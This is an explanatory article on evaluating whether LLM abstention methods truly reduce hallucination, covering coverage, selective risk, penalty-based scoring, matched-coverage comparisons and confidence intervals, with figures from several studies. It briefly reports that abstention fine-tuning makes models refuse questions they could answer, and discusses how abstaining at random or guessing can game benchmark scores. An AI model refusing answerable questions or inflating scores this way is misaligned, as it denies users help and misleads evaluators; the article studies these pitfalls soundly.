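# How much evidence is needed to claim that an abstention method reduces hallucination

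## What is being claimed when a method is said to reduce hallucination by abstaining?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any factual question, usually just as fluently when they have no reliable basis for the answer. The false statements that result are called hallucinations. An abstention method tries to reduce them by letting the model decline questions it would probably get wrong, since a reply of "I don't know" doesn't mislead anyone. But the model will sometimes also decline questions it would have got right. The claim that a method reduces hallucination can therefore mean that the model has become more reliable, or only that it answers fewer questions.

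### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on such a paper. 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that they had done so in their own work.

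Abstention research has to count hallucinations and abstentions separately. For this purpose, a hallucination is a wrong answer, and an abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer. If both counted as failures, replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" would not change the number of failures.

Models decline for other reasons too. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and separates three reasons for abstaining: the question has no clear answer, the model's confidence is too low, or the request conflicts with human values. A chatbot that refuses to help with a crime abstains in this sense, but the refusal doesn't affect how often it gets facts wrong. The low-confidence case is the main one that matters for a hallucination count.

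Papers differ on whether a hedged wrong guess counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues class "I am not sure but maybe ..." as expressed uncertainty, so they don't count a wrong guess after those words as a hallucination. In *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of hard factual questions, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) count a reply as an abstention only if it contains no answer, so they would grade the same hedged reply on whether the guess is correct.

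Suppose a judge (the model, rule or person that grades replies) sorts the replies to 100 questions into 40 correct, 30 wrong and 30 abstentions. Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, is 70%. Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, is 30 out of 70, or 43%. Together, these two values are called an operating point.

### Two families of method

Selective answering does not change the model. A separate program gives each answer a confidence score, which should be higher the more likely the answer is to be correct, and passes on only the answers that score above a threshold. A simple version asks the model the same question ten times and uses the share of matching answers as the score. With a threshold of 0.7, a capital city given nine times out of ten reaches the user, while a birth date given four times out of ten is replaced with "I don't know". Raising the threshold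 to 0.9 gives another operating point without retraining, so one set of scored answers yields many operating points.

Abstention training changes the model itself. In Yang and colleagues' method, as described by Wen and colleagues, the researchers replace the model's wrong or uncertain replies with "I don't know" and fine-tune the model (train it further) on the edited data. The trained model then declines without a separate threshold to adjust. It normally has one operating point, and getting another requires changing the prompt or training again.

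Wen and colleagues cite two groups who found that such fine-tuning also makes models refuse more questions they should have answered. They cite another group that argues the ability to abstain is independent of the task, but one that found it generalises poorly across domains and models.

A before-and-after comparison also captures different changes for the two families. Selective answering leaves the underlying answers the same and can only remove some of them. Training can add abstentions while also turning wrong answers into right ones and right ones into wrong ones, and a single error figure combines all of these changes.

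### One set of replies, three hallucination rates

A hallucination rate is a share of wrong answers, and at least three denominators are in use. With *c* correct answers, *w* wrong answers and *a* abstentions, the rate may be:

- *w* / (*c* + *w* + *a*), wrong answers among all questions. This is the chance that someone who asks a question receives a false answer.
- *w* / (*c* + *w*), wrong answers among answered questions. This is selective risk, the chance that an answer is false once the model has given one.
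- *w* / (*w* + *a*), wrong answers among questions that the model did not get right. This is how often the model guessed wrongly when it had no correct answer to give.

The example above gives 30%, 43% and 50%. All three figures are correct, but each means very little without its denominator. They can also move in different directions. The table shows two changes, using the same 100 questions. In one, the system discards half of the model's answers at random. In the other, the model learns the answers to 20 questions it used to decline.

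| | Original | Half the answers dropped at random | 20 abstentions become correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Abstained | 30 | 65 | 10 |
| Wrong among all questions | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Wrong among answered questions | 43% | 43% | 33% |
| Wrong among questions not got right | 50% | 19% | 75% |

Dropping answers by coin toss cuts two of the rates by half or more, even though it requires no ability to tell which answers are wrong. Learning 20 new facts is clearly an improvement, but it raises one rate from 50% to 75%.

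### The figures from AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the firm Artificial Analysis runs on new models, uses the last of these denominators. Artificial Analysis prompts the model to answer only if it is confident, and states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or abstaining. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect replies divided by the total of incorrect, partly correct and abstaining replies. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and the firm runs each model on them once.

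The gaps between leading models in late 2026 are wide. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, both at their highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from three weeks earlier, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 50%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

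These figures are percentages of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42%, and wrong answers make up about 5% of all questions. Opus 5.5 has a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 48 on the benchmark, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together these imply that it answers about 65% of questions correctly and 17% wrongly, or roughly one wrong answer in every six questions.

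Changing the denominator can also erase a difference between models. In results that Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a rate of 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, against 39% for GPT-5. Per 100 questions, Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones, and GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong and 39 right. Among replies that were plainly right or plainly wrong, the error rates are therefore 58% and 56%, so a user had about the same reason to doubt an answer from either model.

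Under this definition, a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, the best possible. Even on the net score, Jackson and colleagues point out, such a model would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They add that the case is rare in practice, since all 36 attempted at least 42% of the questions.

### Why a measured rate is not the true rate

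A test set is a sample. Developers and users want to know the error rate over all the questions of that kind that people might ask, and a test of 100 or 3,000 questions only estimates it. A different sample would have included a few more or a few fewer questions that the model happens to get wrong, so the measured error rate would have been different even though the model was the same.

A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty comes from sampling. For 30 wrong answers in 100 questions, a standard 95% interval runs from about 22% to 40%. If a researcher repeatedly drew fresh sets of 100 questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 22% and 40%. The interval also doesn't account for problems that more questions would not fix, such as a judge that misgrades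 replies or test questions unlike the ones users ask.

Running the same test again does not replace an interval. Jackson and colleagues justify scoring each model on a single pass by reporting that, for a sample of models, the benchmark's main score had a standard deviation below 0.005 over ten repetitions. Those repetitions reused the same questions, so they show that the models' replies vary little from run to run, but not how much the score would change on a different 6,000 questions.

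### Four different claims

A paper on an abstention method may be making any of four claims, and the wording often slides from one to another.

The most modest claim is that the method reduces the total number of wrong answers. The coin toss in the table does this, but it also loses half the correct answers. To support the claim, a paper needs to report the counts of correct, wrong and abstaining replies on the same questions, with and without the method. The correct count is needed to show how many correct answers the method loses.

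A lower selective risk is a stronger claim, because it means that the answers a user receives are more often right. Declining questions at random will not lower selective risk, but raising the threshold on almost any sensible confidence score will, because the questions still answered tend to be the easy ones. The evidence for this claim is the error rate among answered questions, reported with an uncertainty interval and the coverage. Two methods should be compared at matched coverage, with both answering the same share of questions.

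Many authors actually want to claim that their method is better at choosing which questions to decline. Suppose two methods each withhold 20 answers from the earlier model, which gave 40 correct and 30 wrong answers. One withholds 15 wrong answers and 5 correct ones, leaving a selective risk of 30%, while the other withholds 10 of each, leaving 40%. Coverage is 50% in both cases and the underlying answers are identical, so the difference in risk comes only from which answers each method withheld. A paper can show better selection at one matched coverage or over the whole range of thresholds, with a summary such as AURC (the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage) or AUROC (the probability that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one).

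A comparison between two models seldom isolates that choice. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, based on a fall in the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate from 92% to 51%, and that accuracy did not suffer. If so, wrong answers as a share of all questions fell by at least two fifths, and selective risk also fell, so the result is good on either of the first two claims. It does not show whether Astra is better at identifying its own likely mistakes, because a model can give fewer wrong answers by declining more often, without ranking its answers any better than before.

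Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Of the answers that a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Calibration can improve without any change in which questions the system declines. For example, halving both the confidence scores and the abstention threshold changes the system's calibration but leaves its answers the same. A system that is right on 57% of its answers and gives each one a confidence of 57% is perfectly calibrated on average, but its identical scores are useless for deciding which answers to withhold. A calibration claim therefore needs its own evidence, which should include many graded answers with their stated confidences and an estimate of calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.

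## How can a real improvement be told from simply answering less?

An abstention method has to do better than dropping answers at random. Random dropping reduces the number of wrong answers but leaves selective risk (the error rate among the answers given) unchanged, because it removes correct and wrong answers in the same proportion.

Random abstention gives a baseline for any abstention method. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) expresses the share of all questions answered wrongly as coverage (the share of questions answered) multiplied by selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong), so lowering either one reduces it. The baseline is the method's coverage multiplied by the model's original selective risk. Suppose a model that answers every question gets 40% wrong, and a method brings this down to 22% while answering 55% of the questions. The method has done no better than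 random abstention, since 55% of 40% is 22%. If only 10% of all questions were answered wrongly at the same coverage, the method would have removed more than half of the errors that random abstention would have left.

Two systems are easy to compare when one gives at least as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models describe people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each got 38.80% of the descriptions right. Llama got 30.00% wrong and Gemma 58.67%, because Llama declined more often. Llama is therefore better on any score that ranks an abstention above a wrong answer. Usually, though, the method that declines more also loses some right answers, and someone has to decide how many right answers are worth giving up to avoid a wrong one.

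### Every single score puts a price on an abstention

Any score that adds up points over all questions assigns a value to abstaining relative to answering correctly or wrongly, whether or not its users notice. Rescaling the points does not change which system scores higher, so let a correct answer earn 1 point and a wrong answer 0. An abstention then earns some value *t*, so withholding a wrong answer gains *t* points and withholding a right answer loses 1 − *t*.

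Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, work out *t* for common scores. Accuracy over all questions counts an abstention as a wrong answer, so *t* is 0. The hallucination rate over all questions counts it as a correct answer, so *t* is 1. Accuracy minus the hallucination rate puts an abstention halfway between the two, so *t* is 0.5.

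When *t* is 0, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. When *t* is above 0, abstaining at random can raise a weak model's score. For example, a model with 40 right and 60 wrong answers scores −20 on correct minus wrong. Withholding half of its answers by coin toss leaves, on average, 20 right and 30 wrong, which raises the score to −10 even though the choice of which answers to withhold had nothing to do with whether they were right.

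Selective risk ignores abstentions, so it doesn't require choosing a penalty for them. But a model that answers only one easy question in a hundred, and gets it right, has a perfect score.

The same trade-off can be expressed as a penalty for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the abstention's 0 only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call this value, the same *t* as before, the correctness threshold in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

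Zhang and colleagues describe two models that show how much depends on the price. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of its answers right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% right. Per 100 questions, that is 4.95 right and 0.05 wrong answers against 72 right and 8 wrong. The 5% model has the better hallucination rate, and the 80% model has the better accuracy. Their scores under a penalty are 4.95 − 0.05*L* and 72 − 8*L*:

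| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Model answering 5% | Model answering 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.95 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.90 | 64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.80 | 48 |
| 8.43 | 0.89 | 4.53 | 4.53 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 4.50 | 0 |

The 80% model gives 67.05 more right answers and 7.95 more wrong ones than the other model, so the break-even penalty is 67.05 divided by 7.95, or about 8.4. The matching threshold is 0.89 because about 89% of the 75 additional answers are correct. Those answers are worth having if the user needs less certainty than that, and harmful if the user needs more.

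### Comparing methods at the same coverage

A penalty shows which of these two models is more useful, but not which is better at choosing what to decline. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the 80% model might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. To find out, a researcher has to compare the models at matched coverage.

The procedure is simple when one of the methods has an adjustable threshold. Suppose a model trained to abstain answers 600 of 1,000 test questions. The researcher sorts the selective answering system's 1,000 answers by confidence score and keeps the top 600, breaking ties at the cutoff randomly. Both methods then have 600 answers, and the one with fewer errors has the lower selective risk.

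Comparing methods at the same coverage removes the need to agree on a penalty *L* for wrong answers. The penalty score equals coverage × (1 − (1 + *L*) × selective risk), so at equal coverage the method with the lower risk scores higher at every value of *L*. It also gives fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Random abstention gets no advantage in this comparison, because its expected risk is the same at every coverage.

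*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) shows why matching coverage matters. It compares two ways of training a model to abstain, one using labels that mark which answers are wrong and the other using a signal of doubt that needs no labels. The label-based models answered only about 15% to 50% of the questions, so raw hallucination counts would have strongly favored them. At matched coverage on 700 test questions, the researchers did not detect a difference in hallucination between the two methods.

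As a control in the same experiment, the researchers gave a model extra training on the questions with the most doubtful signal but did not teach it to decline them. It still answered nearly everything and hallucinated as much as the original model, so extra practice on hard questions does not explain the reduction.

Coverage can normally be matched only by removing answers, because a threshold cannot recover an answer that a trained model never gave. The researcher therefore has to adjust the selective answering system to the trained model's coverage, and the result applies at that coverage. Retraining does not offer much control over coverage either. When Zhang and colleagues trained models with three different rewards for abstaining, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

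### Answering better or abstaining better

Even at matched coverage, a method can do better either by withholding more of the wrong answers or by producing fewer of them in the first place. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects with an exact formula.

Start with a model that answers every question. After abstention training, the number of errors left is the original number, minus the net number of corrections, minus the wrong answers replaced by abstentions. Dividing by the number of answered questions gives

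selective risk = *r*₀ / coverage − *G* − *D* × (1 − coverage) / coverage

Here *r*₀ is the error rate before any abstention. *G*, answering ability, is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of questions still answered. *D*, distinguishing ability, is the share of declined questions that the original model had got wrong. If two methods are applied to the same model at the same coverage, any difference in risk must come from *G*, *D* or both, because everything else is fixed.

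For example, suppose the original model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. After training, the new model declines 40 questions, 32 of which the original got wrong. Among the 60 it answers, it corrects 6 of the original's errors and makes 2 new ones. That leaves 50 − 4 − 32 = 14 errors in 60 answers, a selective risk of 23%. Answering ability is 4/60, or 7%, and distinguishing ability is 32/40, or 80%. Declining 40 questions at random would catch 20 wrong answers on average, for a distinguishing ability of 50%, so the baseline for *D* is the original error rate, *r*₀, rather than zero.

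One limitation of the formula is that it counts declining a question as a good decision if the original model got it wrong, even if the trained model would now answer it correctly.

Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), which answered three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA) from memory. They first compared TruthRL with selective answering on the same starting models, using three confidence scores of increasing strength for selective answering. TruthRL trains a model by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's replies +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and, by default, 0 for an abstention.

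The weakest score, the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, had a mean distinguishing ability of 59.47%, only slightly above the coin's result of about 55% on the same data. Asking the model whether its own answer is true scored 74.84%. Semantic entropy, the strongest of the three, samples ten more answers and groups them by meaning, with a wide spread of meanings indicating low confidence. It reached 84.64%, and TruthRL reached 84.29%.

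TruthRL was no better at choosing what to decline than a good confidence score on the untrained model. Its average selective risk was still lower, at 26.93% against 31.29%, because it answered better. Its answering ability was positive in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with a mean of 5.07%. Selective answering doesn't change the model's answers, so its answering ability is zero by definition.

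Results for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA show how much the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. TruthRL answered 72.7% of the questions, with a risk of 16.2%. At the same coverage, the risk would be about 40% with random abstention, about 38% with the average-probability score, and 22.1% with semantic entropy. Comparing TruthRL only with the average-probability score would suggest that abstention training reduced risk by about 22 points, but thresholding semantic entropy on the original model achieves about 16 of those points.

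If the remaining advantage comes from better answers, ordinary training for accuracy should provide it too. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a two-step method, TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). They trained each model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then applied a threshold to a confidence score. One of the scores they used came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct.

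The researchers compared TAPS with TruthRL and two other forms of abstention training. R-Tuning fine-tunes the model to say after each answer whether it is sure or unsure, and they counted "unsure" as an abstention. UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. The table gives the mean selective risk over the nine combinations, always at the coverage of the method in the left column.

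| Abstention training method | Its own risk | Untrained model, semantic entropy | Untrained model, probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 23.61% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward +0.5 | 28.08% | 31.40% | 31.46% | 25.95% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.93% | 31.29% | 31.46% | 26.04% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.33% | 30.97% | 31.18% | 25.88% |
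| UCPO | 31.96% | 24.63% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

In these tests, R-Tuning and UCPO did worse on average than a threshold on the model they started from, so a researcher could have had a lower average error rate at the same coverage without training the model. Both methods may still have reduced hallucination compared with the starting model answering every question.

The result against TruthRL is less clear. TAPS with the probe had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its mean risk was 1.5 points lower. But all of that advantage comes from Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5.05 points. On the other two models, TAPS had a risk 0.30 points higher on average. The evidence for the accuracy training itself is more consistent. The training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the same threshold method on the untrained model, by 3.55 points on average.

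But training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. AURC fell after accuracy training in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score, so in the other 8 the better answers did not make up for the worse confidence ranking.

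### What a stated penalty does to the result

Kalai and colleagues asked whether a method that reduces hallucination would look like an improvement to a developer who watches a benchmark's main score.

They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the benchmark, which grades replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper describes an ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible while not attempting those it is not confident about. That description sets no confidence threshold for answering. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers often report plain accuracy on the benchmark, despite its creators' intentions.

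The method was a basic consistency check in which a model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. The researchers tested this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. They compared the check with the average result of the same two answers, so that luck in sampling would not favour either side.

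The prompts also varied in how much scoring information they gave. An open-rubric prompt states how much credit an abstention earns, while a closed-rubric prompt doesn't mention scoring. The table shows the mean score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Closed, *L* = 0 | Closed, *L* = 1 | Open, *L* = 0 | Open, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
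| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

All 16 differences are statistically significant (*p* < 0.00001) in a paired permutation test. The test randomly swapped the "with" and "without" labels on each question, repeated this 200,000 times, and counted how often a difference as large as the observed one appeared by chance.

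The check lowered every model's score on plain accuracy with a closed rubric, but raised every model's score when the same replies were graded with a one-point penalty per wrong answer. Sampling noise cannot explain the reversal, because only the penalty changed.

The closed-rubric scores also show whether the check did better than abstaining at random. Subtracting the *L* = 1 score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, and adding that share to accuracy gives the coverage.

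| Model | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Wrong if the model had abstained at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 70% | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 93% → 56% | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 96% → 51% | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% → 54% | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 24% |

The two-answer check beat random abstention for all four models, by a wide margin for three and a narrow one for Claude, which already declined a third of the questions without it. For Gemini, the check removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions, so it improves the overall score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. That threshold is lower for the other three models. The experiment did not compare the check with another method at the same coverage, so it can't show whether the check is better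 than some other confidence score at selecting which questions to answer.

In the open-rubric results, the gains of one or two points at *L* = 0 come from choosing between answers rather than from abstaining. The prompt there tells the model never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, where they used the original check, it again improved the scores of all four models. Without it, all four scored below the zero that a model would get by declining every question.

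Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models. With a closed rubric, o4-mini ranked higher, with an accuracy of 20.6% to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini to only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined 63.2%. Deducting about a twelfth of a point for each wrong answer is enough to reverse the ranking.

When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, each answered at least 98% of the questions, so this was in effect a comparison at matched coverage. Accuracy was 21.8% for GPT-5-mini and 20.2% for o4-mini, which shows that o4-mini's higher accuracy without that prompt came from guessing more. The results also give an estimate of how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to decline. Its usual behaviour produced 5.8 fewer right answers and 55.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than forced guessing did. About 91%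 of the answers it withheld were therefore wrong, compared with 78% if it had withheld answers at random.

### When the user cares about only one operating point

Comparing systems at matched coverage can seem artificial. A company that deploys a chatbot will run it at one setting and has no reason to care how it would perform if it answered the same number of questions as a competitor's. If the competitor's model has fixed coverage, the comparison may use a setting that nobody would choose in practice.

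It helps to compare methods at a coverage chosen for practical reasons. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on abstention in scientific reasoning, reports selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage, which it describes as practically relevant. A service that must answer at least 80% of its users' questions can use such a figure directly. The choice of coverage can matter a good deal because a method that is better at one level may be worse at another. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL's answers on Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, but TAPS did better near the top of the coverage range that both could reach.

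Someone who only wants to choose between two finished systems doesn't need to match them if they can say how bad a wrong answer is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does this with the utility coverage × (1 − selective risk − *t*). The utility is positive only if the share of given answers that are correct exceeds the threshold *t*, and it is zero for a system that always abstains.

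In Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama on TriviaQA, UCPO answered 74.2% of the questions with a risk of 7.4%, and TruthRL answered 90.1% with a risk of 10.8%. At a threshold of 0.5, TruthRL has the higher utility, 0.35 against 0.32. At 0.75 UCPO is just ahead, and at 0.9 only UCPO's utility is positive. The ranking changes at a threshold of about 0.73, which corresponds to a penalty of 2.7. A developer would probably choose TruthRL for a trivia app but not for a medical service.

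The penalty for a wrong answer is often unknown. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a false statement about how many people a lift can carry, and that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Stating one in the prompt helps only if the model adjusts its behaviour to it. Researchers who set the penalty after seeing the results can choose one at which their own method scores best.

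Scoring with a stated penalty shows which system is better overall, but not whether it is better at deciding when to abstain, which many papers also try to establish. On the same Llama and TriviaQA test, TruthRL had a risk of 10.8% and semantic entropy 13.5% at matched coverage, so TruthRL scores higher whatever the penalty, and a user should prefer it. But the original model had wrongly answered 70.7% of the questions TruthRL declined, against 72.0% of those semantic entropy declined, so TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

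## How precisely is the error rate among answered questions known?

Only the questions a system answers help to measure its selective risk. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and a system declines 450 of them and gets 5 of the other 50 wrong. Its measured selective risk is 10%, but this estimate comes from a sample of 50, not 500. The declined questions do help to estimate coverage and the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is 1% here, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 2.3%.

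The error rate is measured only on answered questions, so the sample shrinks as a method abstains more. With *m* answers and a measured error rate *r*, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is about √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *m*). If the error rate stays the same, answering a quarter of the questions instead of all of them doubles the standard error.

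Abstention usually lowers the error rate among answered questions too, which makes the standard error smaller, but often not by enough to offset having fewer answers. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompts that encourage abstention, tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA. With no special instructions, the model answered 97% of the questions and got 53.3% of its answers wrong, with a reported uncertainty of 0.8 points. When the prompt told it to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% and got 22.0% wrong, with an uncertainty of 1.3 points. The uncertainty therefore rose from about 1.5% of the error rate to about 6%.

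When the error rate among answered questions is low, the precision of its estimate depends mainly on the number of errors observed. With *k* errors, the standard error is about 1/√*k* times the error rate, so with 5 errors it is about 45% of the error rate.

### Normal, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

The simplest 95% interval is the measured risk plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the normal approximation, which treats the measured risk as if it followed a bell curve around the true risk. For 5 errors in 50 answers, the interval runs from 1.7% to 18.3%.

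The Wilson interval uses the bell curve more carefully. It includes every possible true risk that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, but calculates the standard error from that possible true risk instead of from the measured one. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*r* + *z*²/(2*m*) ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*m* + *z*²/(4*m*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*m*)

If a model makes 5 errors in 50 answers, its measured error rate is 10%, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 21%. The true error rate could plausibly be less than half the measured rate or more than twice as high.

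The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. For 5 errors in 50 answers, the upper limit is the true risk at which a sample of that size would have a 2.5% chance of containing 5 or fewer errors, and the lower limit is the true risk at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing 5 or more. For *k* errors in *m* answers, statistical software computes the lower limit as the 2.5% quantile of Beta(*k*, *m* − *k* + 1) and the upper limit as the 97.5% quantile of Beta(*k* + 1, *m* − *k*). With no errors, the lower limit is zero.

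| Errors / answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 500 | 7.4% to 12.6% | 7.7% to 12.9% | 7.5% to 13.0% |
| 5 / 50 | 1.7% to 18.3% | 4.3% to 21.4% | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 0 / 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |

With 500 answers, the choice of interval method hardly matters. With 50, the normal approximation puts both limits too low. The lower limit is negative when there are one, two or three errors, and when there are none, the interval implies that the system never makes a mistake.

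Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal approximation by simulating tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test questions, also contained the true value too rarely. Bowyer and his co-authors advise against the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For selective risk, this minimum applies to the number of answers, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions can be too small if the system answers only 10% of them.

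They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide for ordinary reporting. However, a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true error rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, while the Wilson interval can fall slightly short for some values. Wilson is therefore a good default for reporting an error rate, and Clopper-Pearson is better for promising an upper limit.

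All of these intervals assume that the questions are independent. If a test has ten questions about each passage, a model that misreads one passage may get all ten wrong, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate.

### Three errors against two

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested two ways of making a model abstain, separately and together. One is an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The other is a gate, a separate program that blocks an answer if the model's replies vary too much or share too few words with the supplied text. On 50 questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's hallucination rate was 50% with neither, 6% with the instruction alone and 4% with both.

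If the error rate on 50 questions falls from 6% to 4%, it has fallen by a third, but the number of errors has only gone from three to two. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two rates are 2% to 16% and 1% to 13%. A net difference of one question could easily be due to chance, even though both versions were tested on the same questions.

The rates are lower than the error rate among answered questions because their denominator includes questions the model declined. Hintsanen wrote 40 of the 50 questions so that the model should decline, for example because the supplied text didn't contain the answer or because two sources disagreed. With the instruction alone, the model gave 12 answers, 3 of them wrong. With both methods, it gave 11, 2 of them wrong. Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, therefore went from 25% to 18%, with intervals of 9% to 53% and 5% to 48%.

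GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had a hallucination rate of 0% with the instruction and the gate combined. For zero errors in 50 questions, the upper limit on that rate is about 7%. But each model answered only nine questions, and for zero errors in nine answers, the upper limit on selective risk is 30%. Both models also made no errors with the instruction alone, so these results can't show that adding the gate reduced errors.

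Other differences in the study are too large to be sampling noise. GPT-3.5-turbo went from 25 wrong answers with neither method to 2 with both. In another test, of 100 questions with no supplied text, it answered 38 with the instruction alone (interval 29% to 48%) and none with both methods (0% to 4%). This is good evidence that the gate makes the model decline more reliably when it has no supplied text. The test can't measure selective risk, because Hintsanen counted every answer in it as a hallucination. Hintsanen did no significance tests, describes the work as a demonstration of the mechanism, and calls for larger tests.

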